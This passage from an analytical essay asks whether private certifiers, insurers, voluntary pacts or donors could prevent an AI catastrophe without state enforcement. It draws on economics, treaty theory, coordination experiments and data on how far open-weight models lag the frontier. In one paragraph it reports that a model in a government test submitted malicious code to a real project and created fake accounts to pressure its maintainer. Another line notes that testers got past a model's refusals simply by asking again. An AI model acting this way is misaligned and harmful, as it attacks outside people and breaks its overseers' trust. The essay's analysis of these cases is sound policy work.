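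Ball's scheme needs courts as well as licences, since immunity matters only if victims could otherwise sue. It also needs legislators willing to grant that immunity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's SB 813 would, in its 2025 form, have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. An analysis for the California Legislature records that both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys opposed the bill. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) had no such defence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework for independent assessments and mentions no protection from lawsuits. Without that protection,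 developers have much less reason to volunteer.

### Captured regulators and lenient auditors

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Private regulators seem especially exposed to this, because those companies pay them and can switch to a competitor. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were neither liable for their mistakes nor formally overseen by the government. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American aviation authority had too little money to supervise Boeing's own safety checks properly.

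Ball replies that public regulators are captured too, by other interest groups as well as the companies they oversee. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all want to slow down a technology that competes with them, and a single AI regulator would give them one place to lobby. For private regulators, he suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting their share of the staff. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but would not change who pays the regulators' fees.

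Hadfield and Clark expect competition to help, because private regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. They also think a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. That advantage disappears at the frontier, where there may be no more developers than regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market.

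Ball proposes a harsher remedy for leniency. If a developer approved by a lenient certifier caused a major disaster, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and its other customers would lose their immunity too. So careful companies would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if most of the industry used the same one, a government might hesitate to expose all of that certifier's customers to lawsuits at once. California has taken a milder approach. CIO Dive reports that a companion law to SB 813 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

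All these remedies require someone to notice that a regulator is lax. A government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and withdraw the licence of the worst. It cannot do the same for catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one would both have perfect records until the first disaster. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it supposedly lacks.

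### Whether private rules crowd out public ones

Another objection is that private rules may prevent better public ones. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation. If the private rules look adequate, voters may stop worrying and legislators may turn to other issues. The public could then be less safe than if the industry had done nothing.

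Alaga and Schuett think people are unlikely to rely too heavily on pausing, because experts broadly agree that AI needs several layers of protection. They also expect each pause to draw attention to the danger and make legislation easier to pass. Private testing can also show legislators what to require. The California committee reports that in 2024 Anthropic wanted companies, governments and academics to develop outside testing by trial and error. By June 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests, with powers to block unsafe models. This is evidence that private testing need not turn a company against public rules, though a company that already pays for tests has less to lose from a rule that makes its rivals pay too.

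The objection applies more directly to Ball's scheme, which deliberately replaces some lawsuits with private certification. Whether the public gains depends on how well those lawsuits would have worked. If developers could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, even a moderately strict certifier might be an improvement.

The threat of public rules can also give companies a reason to follow private ones. In the earlier example, suppose that cheating leads to a law so costly that every developer loses 10 per period instead of earning 4. The weight on the future needed to prevent cheating falls from 0.77 to 0.5. But the threat works only if legislators would pass the law when companies cheat and not otherwise. If a law will pass whatever companies do, or will never pass, they cannot change that by following the private rules. A minimal state could not make the threat, because it does not regulate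 safety. And companies that respond to the threat need only be careful enough to satisfy legislators, who may ask for much less than it would take to prevent a catastrophe.

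## The case against relying on states

Most of these private schemes rely on a state, if only for its courts or the threat of legislation. Some economists doubt that anyone should rely on states for protection. A few think protection doesn't need a state, while others make the narrower claim that governments are bad at preventing rare disasters.

### Protection as an ordinary service

The economist Gustave de Molinari, in *The Production of Security* (1849), applied the case for free trade to government. He argued that competition lowers the price of other commodities and that security is a commodity too, so no government should be able to stop another from competing with it. Customers would ask whether a protector was strong enough, whether it might attack them itself, and whether a rival offered better terms. Molinari expected each company to serve one area, since policing a place with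 only a few clients would not be profitable. If a company charged too much, its customers could switch to a neighbouring company or a new one. According to an introduction to a later edition, he eventually gave up part of this position and supported a single private company instead of competing ones.

The argument works for guards and courts, whose services a company can refuse to people who don't pay. But someone who stopped paying a company that prevented AI catastrophes would be as safe as before. The freedom to leave, which is supposed to keep protectors honest, would let everyone free ride.

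The American economist Murray Rothbard extended the idea to foreign invasion in *For a New Liberty*. Americans who feared a Soviet attack would subscribe to submarines or anti-missile systems, and pacifists would pay nothing. He argued that other countries would have little reason to attack a stateless America because it would threaten nobody. An invader would have no officials to give orders through and would face endless guerrilla war. Rothbard conceded that if a single town in Wyoming tried this, the United States would probably crush it, so a stateless territory's chances depend on its size.

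Subscriptions don't solve the free-rider problem. Rothbard's other points apply only to an enemy that responds to provocation or wants to rule the people it conquers, not to an engineered virus that escapes by accident. A large stateless territory is not much safer than a small one, since a stateless half of the world would still be exposed to an AI model trained in the other half.

### Insurers as defenders

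Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a follower of Rothbard, argues in *The Private Production of Defense*, an essay for the Mises Institute, that insurers would organise the defence. Insurers pay for their customers' losses, so they gain by preventing attacks. They own property in many countries and share risks through reinsurance. They would insure only against unprovoked attacks, so customers would have to behave peacefully, and known aggressors could not get cover. If a state invaded anyway, the insurers would fight back and target its leaders.

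Hoppe's case rests on the claim that defence is divisible, meaning that an insurer can protect and charge each owner separately. He argues that an earthquake strikes a whole region, but an attacker picks valuable targets, so each property has its own risk. He blames states for indiscriminate destruction in war because they treat every citizen of an enemy country as an enemy. However, an AI catastrophe could be as indiscriminate as an earthquake and affect the whole world, whether or not a state caused it.

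In *National Defense*, a chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman (1995) shows why insurers would not pay to prevent such a disaster. Suppose each home faces an expected loss of $100 a year, and a defence system costing $30 per home would cut this to $20. An insurer that paid for the system would have to charge at least $50. A rival that paid nothing towards it could charge just over $20, because the system would protect its customers too. The first insurer would lose its customers, the system would lose its funding, and everyone's expected loss would return to $100.

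Danneskjöld (2011), a critic from within the school, points out in *Free Rider Problems in Insurance-Based Private Defense* that an invader could bankrupt an insurer by destroying property it covers, perhaps a dozen factories or skyscrapers. Uninsured people might then be safer than customers, although they would bear any damage themselves. An accident would not single out the insured, but a global one would still bankrupt insurers because all the claims would come at once. Mises Wire's *Anarcho-Capitalism* lists the difficulty of paying for military defence and epidemic control among the objections to a stateless society.

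### David Friedman's hard problem

David Friedman also wants to do without the state, but he calls national defence "the hard problem". An anti-missile system cannot distinguish warheads aimed at customers from warheads aimed at everyone else. Nor could New Yorkers who had paid for defence ignore a hydrogen bomb on Philadelphia, since the wind might carry the fallout to them. One advantage is that defence is worth far more than it costs. Around 1970, he estimated, a minimal defence of the United States would have cost $20 billion to $40 billion a year and been worth about ten times as much, so even a wasteful way of paying for it might do. He offers several:

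| Method | How it would pay for national defence | Would it work against an AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous contract | Everyone pays, but only if everyone signs | No, since one refusal among eight billion people would stop it |
| Buying the land | A company buys the country, defends it and resells it at a profit | Only for someone who owned a large share of everything at risk |
| Endowed local groups | Communities set up permanent funds, which later pool their money | Only if groups all over the world agreed |
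| Insurers' windfall | Insurers keep premiums that they set before the defence made losses rarer | Only if they had already sold a lot of cover for AI catastrophes |
| Gifts and "tips" | People pay because they feel they ought to | Yes, but they may give far too little |
| Separate services | The defender sells passports, or threatens to leave Hawaii undefended | Only for products such as secure software |

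An entrepreneur can turn a dam from a public good into a private one by secretly buying most of a valley, building the dam and reselling the land for more. In the billion-dollar example, the safety project was worth 100 times its cost, so an investor who owned 1 per cent of everything at stake would break even. But the investor could not count on a higher resale price, because buyers can see a dam but could not easily see that a piece of research had made a catastrophe slightly less likely.

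David Friedman imagines a state that has lost most of its functions and sells tax exemptions to raise money, as the French monarchy did. Local communities set up permanent funds, at first only to pay for their exemptions, and these funds later agree to take over national defence. The funds need endowments because competitors that paid nothing towards defence would undercut an ordinary firm that contributed. But hundreds of such groups would have to reach a worldwide agreement to deal with a danger that crosses every border. National governments find such agreements hard too, even though they already have secure incomes and territories to protect.

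Gifts are the easiest method to apply to AI, because anyone can give from anywhere. David Friedman compares them to the tips people leave for waiters they will never see again. He estimated that Americans tipped about $2 billion a year in total, 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of a minimal defence. Social pressure to give is probably weaker for AI safety, because nobody notices a missing donation the way a waiter notices a missing tip. These methods might raise money for research, but none of them would stop a developer from racing.

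David Friedman would keep a tax-funded government for national defence if every voluntary way of funding it failed. He compares such a government to a gang of bandits that robs the local villages but keeps worse bandits away. Preventing an AI catastrophe is harder than national defence because no defender can confine its work to one country. The theory of stateless defence therefore gives little reason to expect that private suppliers could prevent such a catastrophe without a state.

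### Why governments prepare badly

People who are not anarchists can still object to relying on governments. Leigh argues that voters see no event to reward when prevention succeeds, and some evidence supports him. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

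Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward presidents for disaster relief but not for preparation. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparation mostly pays for public goods. Rescues also get news coverage. The benefits of preparation may appear only after the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant less relief or higher taxes. They also report that ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. They suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention, and cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more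 about relief.

These findings are compatible, since voters may want prevention without knowing which politicians provided it. Both sets of researchers think the United States spends too little on prevention. If voters' ignorance is the problem, publicity could help with AI as well. But these studies concern storms, floods and epidemics, which recur often enough for voters to have some experience of them, whereas an AI catastrophe might have no precedent.

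In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about democracy, arguing that it encourages governments to provide public goods and lets societies correct their mistakes. Marx predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis, but democracies responded to its harms by building welfare states. This is a good argument about harms that build up over decades, but it is less reassuring about an AI race that could last 18 months or a mistake that nobody survives to correct.

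Governments can also create the danger themselves. Hoppe argues that rulers take more risks than private citizens because they can make taxpayers and conscripts bear the consequences. The same incentive could lead a government to build dangerous military AI, and even Huemer granted that governments create existential risks. But companies racing to develop AI also impose risks on others, so abolishing governments would not remove the incentive to take them.

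### Treaties that must enforce themselves

Even a government that protected its own citizens well could free ride on other governments. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between countries. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each country gains more by joining than by staying out, and more by complying than by cheating.

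Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how many countries can keep such a treaty. Suppose a country gives up 4 units of benefit to cooperate, and every country, itself included, gains 3 units for each country that cooperates. If five countries cooperate, each gets 15 − 4 = 11. If one of them defects, it gets 12, because it saves 4 and loses only 3.

The other four can threaten to stop cooperating until the defector makes amends by cooperating alone for a while. But each of them would get only 3 during that time, compared with 11 if they forgave it at once, and the defector knows they would prefer to renegotiate. With only two countries, the threat is credible because the country imposing the punishment gets 3 while the other makes amends, compared with 2 when both cooperate.

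In general, Barrett finds that *N* countries can sustain full cooperation only if

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating. For each country that cooperates, a defector gains *b* and a cooperating country gains *d*. In the example, *b* and *d* are both 3 and *c* is 4, so the limit is 7/3, which rounds down to two countries. If *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 149, the limit is 150. But if 150 countries cooperated, each would gain 446 in the first case and only 1 in the second. Worldwide cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain when countries gain least from it.

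Barrett gets a similar result even when he assumes that countries always keep the treaties they sign, because they can still refuse to join. With five countries in the first example, two sign and get 2 each, while the other three stay out and get 6 each.

Almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, industrial countries gained so much from a ban that each would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restrictions. Barrett recommends enforcing both participation and compliance, but warns that powerful trade restrictions may not be credible.

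Proposals for AI include similar incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans to share the benefits of AI with countries that join an agreement, and to restrict trade in AI products with countries that an international body has not certified. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement and check each other's compliance, and that few other countries share in leading it.

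Having only two leading countries is an advantage, since in Barrett's model two countries can always sustain full cooperation. But the model assumes the two are equal, can each see what the other does, and will keep dealing with each other. As with companies, those assumptions fail if one country can win the race in secret.

The leader may also see no reason to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the value of an agreement with the value of racing. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth 2, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. For a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 1.6. If the risk is 50 per cent, racing is worth 0.8, so the country signs. If the risk is 20 per cent, racing is worth 1.28, so the country refuses unless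 its rival's concessions raise the value of the agreement above that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts that countries' incentives will depend on the size of the lead and on how dangerous they think AI is.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that no rational state would want to build the technology if it had even limited trust that others would not. A treaty would then need little enforcement beyond ways to verify compliance, and the great powers would be in much the same position as the industrial countries at Montreal. But this is true only if their leaders believe that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. A leader who thinks the risk is small will still want to win.

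### What governments have done about AI

The American government's record in 2026 fits some of this criticism. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. All would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. The administration had instead obtained a voluntary accord in September, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as formalising industry self-regulation.

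Industry opposition cannot fully explain the delay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in mid-2026 that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Amodei wanted that body to be a federal agency, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded one under federal oversight, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum that would offer access to frontier models and markets in return for compliance, an incentive similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

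As the racing models predict, the administration publicly opposed heavy regulation because it did not want to slow American companies in the race against China. But Axios also reports that the administration restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because it feared cyberattacks. A government can therefore act before Congress passes a law specifically for frontier AI, at least against a danger it already recognises. These interventions are weaker evidence that it would act in time against a danger without obvious warning signs.

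Some governments also do safety work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes findings that any developer can use. In October 2026 it reported that in a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test gave the public information that a company might have preferred to keep private, but it also showed that public testers can make dangerous mistakes. It exposed an outsider to an attack because the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

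### A poor supplier or none

Defenders of the state can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a bad supplier may still be better than none. David Friedman's example of the bandits is a version of this reply. In the billion-dollar example, a wasteful government that spent $10 billion on the same safety work would still produce $100 billion of expected benefit, while a $500 billion firm acting alone would not fund the work even at $1 billion.

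The objection that states do harm is stronger than the objection that they are wasteful. Suppose a government's safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, but its AI race with another country raises that chance by two in a thousand. The public would be safer if the government did neither. But abolishing one government would not remove the danger if its rival kept racing, and private developers might race just as fast.

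Government failures are a reason not to rely on states alone, especially for restraint, but they don't show that having no state would be safer. They also weaken the case for state-backed private supply, because legislators must first pass laws that compel companies to buy insurance or submit to tests. A minimal state requires less of legislators, but it still leaves uncovered the losses that developers cannot pay.

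Settling the dispute would require comparing how well real governments and the private arrangements that would replace them handle the same danger. To compare testing, researchers could have public and private testers examine the same models, then count how many dangerous flaws each found and how many of those the developers fixed. To compare restraint, they could measure how long developers hold back a risky model under a government order and under their own agreements, subtracting from the government's total any time lost because it encouraged a race. Nobody can run this comparison on extinction, so the evidence has to come from smaller dangers that both governments and private groups have tried to prevent.

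## Whether one careless developer can undo the care of the rest

How many companies a voluntary scheme has to win over depends on whether safety is a weakest-link or a best-shot good. Suppose ten companies can each build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and nine of them take every precaution. If safety is a weakest-link good, the tenth can undo their work, and a voluntary pause fails if any company refuses. In the best-shot case, one laboratory or donor that finds a good enough defence protects everyone, even from the tenth company. Under a minimal state or no state, nobody could force that company to join a pause, so safety without compulsion is far more plausible if it is a best-shot good.

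### Groups that depend on their least careful member

The best-known test of a weakest-link good is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each student in a group of 14 to 16 at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. According to Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991), each student received 60 cents plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, and paid 10 cents for every unit of their own effort.

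Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Free riding never paid, because a student who expected the others to choose 7 did best by choosing 7 too.

Even so, within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had dropped to an effort of 1. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 at once, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent fell to 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but a few rounds of near-perfect cooperation did not make them trust each other once effort cost money again. Similarly, laboratories that a donor pays to be careful may stop being careful when the money runs out.

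Students in fixed pairs did much better, and 90 per cent of them reached 7 within seven rounds. A simple calculation suggests why. If the others choose either 7 or 1, a student earns more on average from choosing 7 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A student with one partner therefore needs to think only that the partner is more likely than not to choose 7. With 15 others who decide independently, the student must be more than 95 per cent sure that each will choose 7. At the same payoffs, a laboratory would need to be about 71 per cent sure of each rival if it had two, and about 93 per cent sure of each if it had nine.

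Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that large groups can succeed when players choose their partners. They had groups of 8 and 24 play the game for 30 rounds. Under the original rules, groups of 8 sometimes settled on the highest effort, 7, but groups of 24 never did. In other groups, two players interacted only if both agreed, and a player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners and rose with the number of partners. Careful players refused to deal with careless ones, who soon raised their effort. In groups of both sizes, everyone ended up choosing 7 and dealing with everyone else, and players earned 40 to 60 per cent more than under the original rules.

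Private companies could exclude a careless AI developer in a similar way, for example by refusing to sell it chips or insurance. In the experiment, though, exclusion also protected the careful players, because an excluded player's low effort no longer reduced their earnings. Excluding an AI developer would put pressure on it but would not protect anyone from a catastrophe it caused.

### Missing a shared target

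When contributions add up, careful people can make up for a careless one. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied this case with a game about climate change. Each of six students started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. They kept what they had left if the fund reached €120, and otherwise risked losing all of it. An equal share was €20, but if one student gave nothing, the other five could still reach the target by giving €24 each.

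Five groups out of ten reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, one did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, a student who gave nothing and took the risk kept €20 on average, the same as one who paid an equal share and was safe. People who think an AI catastrophe unlikely have a similarly weak reason to pay for preventing it.

Those students knew exactly how much protection they needed, but nobody knows at what point AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how people act when they are unsure of the threshold. They divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but every member lost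 €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, and in the others a computer picked it afterwards from a range that the students knew. Before buying, the students made non-binding pledges about how much they would contribute.

| Threshold | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
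| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold falls. A student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, because they also give up its €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding it back adds a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average, so the student buys the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, holding it back adds only a 5 per cent chance, which costs €0.75, so the student keeps the money. The predicted break comes when the range is just under 16 chips wide.

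The students did not benefit from holding back. With the widest range, each would have finished with €30 if all had bought every chip they could, and with €16 if nobody had bought any. But uncertainty made each person's contribution seem to matter less. A developer that trains a slightly more powerful model is in a similar position, since that step probably won't be the one that leads to disaster.

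Better warnings might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version of Milinski's game in which groups that fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. When groups knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three out of ten gave at least $120. When groups learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, seven out of ten gave that much, although with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. With a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, only four out of ten did.

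Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face show that AI agents can escape their limits, but they provide much less information about where catastrophe begins than either warning provided about the threshold.

### What the games leave out

The players in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiment were students who could earn at most about $35 in a two-hour session, so their behavior may not match that of company boards. Higher stakes might make companies more careful, but they also make winning more tempting. The weakest-link game is easier than the real problem in one respect, because nobody gains by being the only careless player, whereas a laboratory that cuts corners may win the race.

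In other respects the students' task was harder than the one AI companies face, because the students could not talk, sign contracts or inspect each other, as companies can. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a group can fail even when its members have no reason to cheat, and that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation much harder, but we can infer little from them about how often AI companies would fail. We also can't use them to determine what kind of good AI safety is, because the experimenters chose how contributions combine.

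### How many developers could cause a catastrophe

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. A safety pact would need only these three companies if no one else could cause a catastrophe, but several other developers are close behind, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares how well open-weight and closed models can hack. The institute gave them 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. During most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

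Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, puts the hacking ability of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth. A lag of half a year can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

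There are also more followers than leaders. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists open-weight models that Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines released or were about to release in July 2026. With Z.ai and the three leaders, that makes at least eight companies. If each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is 86 per cent for three companies, 66 per cent for eight and 36 per cent for twenty.

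The number of developers will probably grow, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing required about sixfold a year. At that rate, even if chips got no cheaper, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train today would cost about $170 million in a year and less than $5 million in three years. Many universities and criminal groups could afford that.

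Once a developer publishes a model's weights, safety depends on the care of the model's users as well as the developer's. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If a dangerous model followed that pattern, safety would depend on its least scrupulous user, as Huemer feared.

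Developers of open models sometimes delay a release for safety reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's skill at exploiting security flaws. But it planned to wait only two weeks, to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but it reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

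This suggests that if one of the leaders builds a model that can cause a catastrophe, several others will be able to within a year, though it doesn't prove that eight companies can cause one today. A pact among the leaders alone would therefore work for some months, much less than the 69 months that the coordinated race takes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The followers might slow down too if they depend on copying the leaders, but they would eventually have to join the pact.

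### When leaders can defend everyone

The lag also gives the leaders time to prepare defences. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A defender who finds and repairs a flaw in a widely used program can protect everyone who uses it, including people who paid nothing.

The non-profit PHP Foundation supports a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Its *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes scanning more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the large frameworks. The foundation's staff used AI models with extended hacking abilities to find flaws, judge how serious they were and, where necessary, write repairs. Many websites share these packages, so a small team could improve the security of a large part of the web.

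The foundation's work is an encouraging example of a best-shot defence. But website owners still have to install the repairs, and a repair can show attackers where to look. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security repairs into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Finding and writing a repair is therefore a best-shot good, while installing it depends on each user. A website that fails to update mostly endangers itself and its own visitors, so the problem is smaller than it would be for a true weakest-link good. It is more serious for a power grid or a hospital. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. In the same article, Henry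 Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### Why viruses and misaligned systems are harder

Engineers can copy a software fix at almost no cost and send it to millions of computers in a day. Defences against a biological attack take much longer to make and deliver. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That eleven-month gap is longer than any of the lags estimated above, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and people had to be persuaded to take them.

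A head start also helps less when defenders don't know what to prepare for. They can search a program for flaws before anyone attacks it, but they can't protect the human body in advance against every virus someone might design. Masks, air filters and early detection work against many diseases, and one donor could pay to develop better versions. But somebody has to install the filters in every building and watch for outbreaks in every country. Riedl and colleagues count epidemics among weakest-link problems because the party that does least to prevent an outbreak largely determines whether it spreads. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that the guardrails on open models can be removed, which matters for biological abilities as well as for hacking. Keeping dangerous abilities out of published weights is therefore likely to matter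 more for biology than for software.

A misaligned system could be easier to contain if a developer well behind the leaders built it. The leaders' stronger AI might detect it, repair the software it tried to exploit and help to shut it down. But if one of the leaders built it, nobody would have a clearly stronger AI to use against it, and the defenders' systems might have the same fault if their developers had trained them in similar ways. Even if one laboratory discovered how to prevent the fault and published the method, a developer in a hurry might not use it if it slowed training down.

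Defending everyone can also conflict with restraint. Leading developers can use their stronger models to protect others only while they stay ahead, which gives them a reason to keep racing. If they paused alone for six months while the followers continued at the same speed, they would lose most or all of the head start they need for this defence. They could use their existing models for defence during the pause, but they would have to finish the work before the followers caught up.

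## Whether private money has paid for protection before

When one good defence can protect everyone, it needs only one willing funder. Private individuals have sometimes paid for protection that others could enjoy for free. Economists have argued for half a century about one example, the lighthouse.

### Private lighthouses in England

A lighthouse looks like a textbook public good because its beam guides every ship in sight, including those whose owners paid nothing. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody would build one for profit without a compulsory levy, since ships at sea could not be made to pay. Samuelson agreed, and added that even a keeper who could charge should not, because letting one more ship see the light costs nothing and a toll might keep some ships away.

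The economist Ronald Coase replied that none of these writers had studied how real lighthouses were funded. *The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) describes the system in England and Wales. Trinity House, a seamen's guild with a royal charter from 1514, had authority over navigation marks but was reluctant to risk its own money on lighthouses. It built none between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses that existed by 1820.

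Someone who wanted to build a lighthouse first collected signatures from shipowners and merchants who said they would benefit from it and were willing to pay for it. The Crown then granted a patent, which allowed the builder to put up the lighthouse and charge a fixed toll on each ton of shipping that passed it. When a ship reached port, an agent worked out from its route which lighthouses it had passed and charged for each one.

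Building private lighthouses was risky. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on the first lighthouses on the Eddystone Rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, and had taken in only £4,000 when a storm in 1703 destroyed the tower and killed him. Other investors rebuilt it. Some owners did far better. After Parliament decided in 1836 to put all of England's lighthouses under Trinity House, the guild paid just under £1.2 million for the remaining private ones, including £445,000 for the Skerries lighthouse.

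Coase concluded that private enterprise can provide lighthouses and that the government had only established and enforced property rights in them. If he is right, a minimal state was enough. But Van Zandt replied in *Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993) that the government did much more for lighthouse owners than for other businesses. Bertrand also challenged Coase's account in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (2006). According to passages that later writers quote from her article, the King set the tolls, imposed them on shipowners, and sometimes enforced payment with fines or prison sentences. Customs officers often collected the tolls. Owners needed official permission to build and had to replace a lighthouse that a storm destroyed.

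Klein (2006) argues in *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?* that Coase showed only that user fees can replace general taxes in paying for a public good. This seems right, because a lighthouse patent let its owner charge ships that had never agreed to buy anything, whereas an ordinary property right lets a baker refuse bread to people who don't pay. Lighthouses run under these patents were therefore supplied privately with the state's backing, and they are no evidence that a minimal state would have been enough.

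### Lights that relied on goodwill

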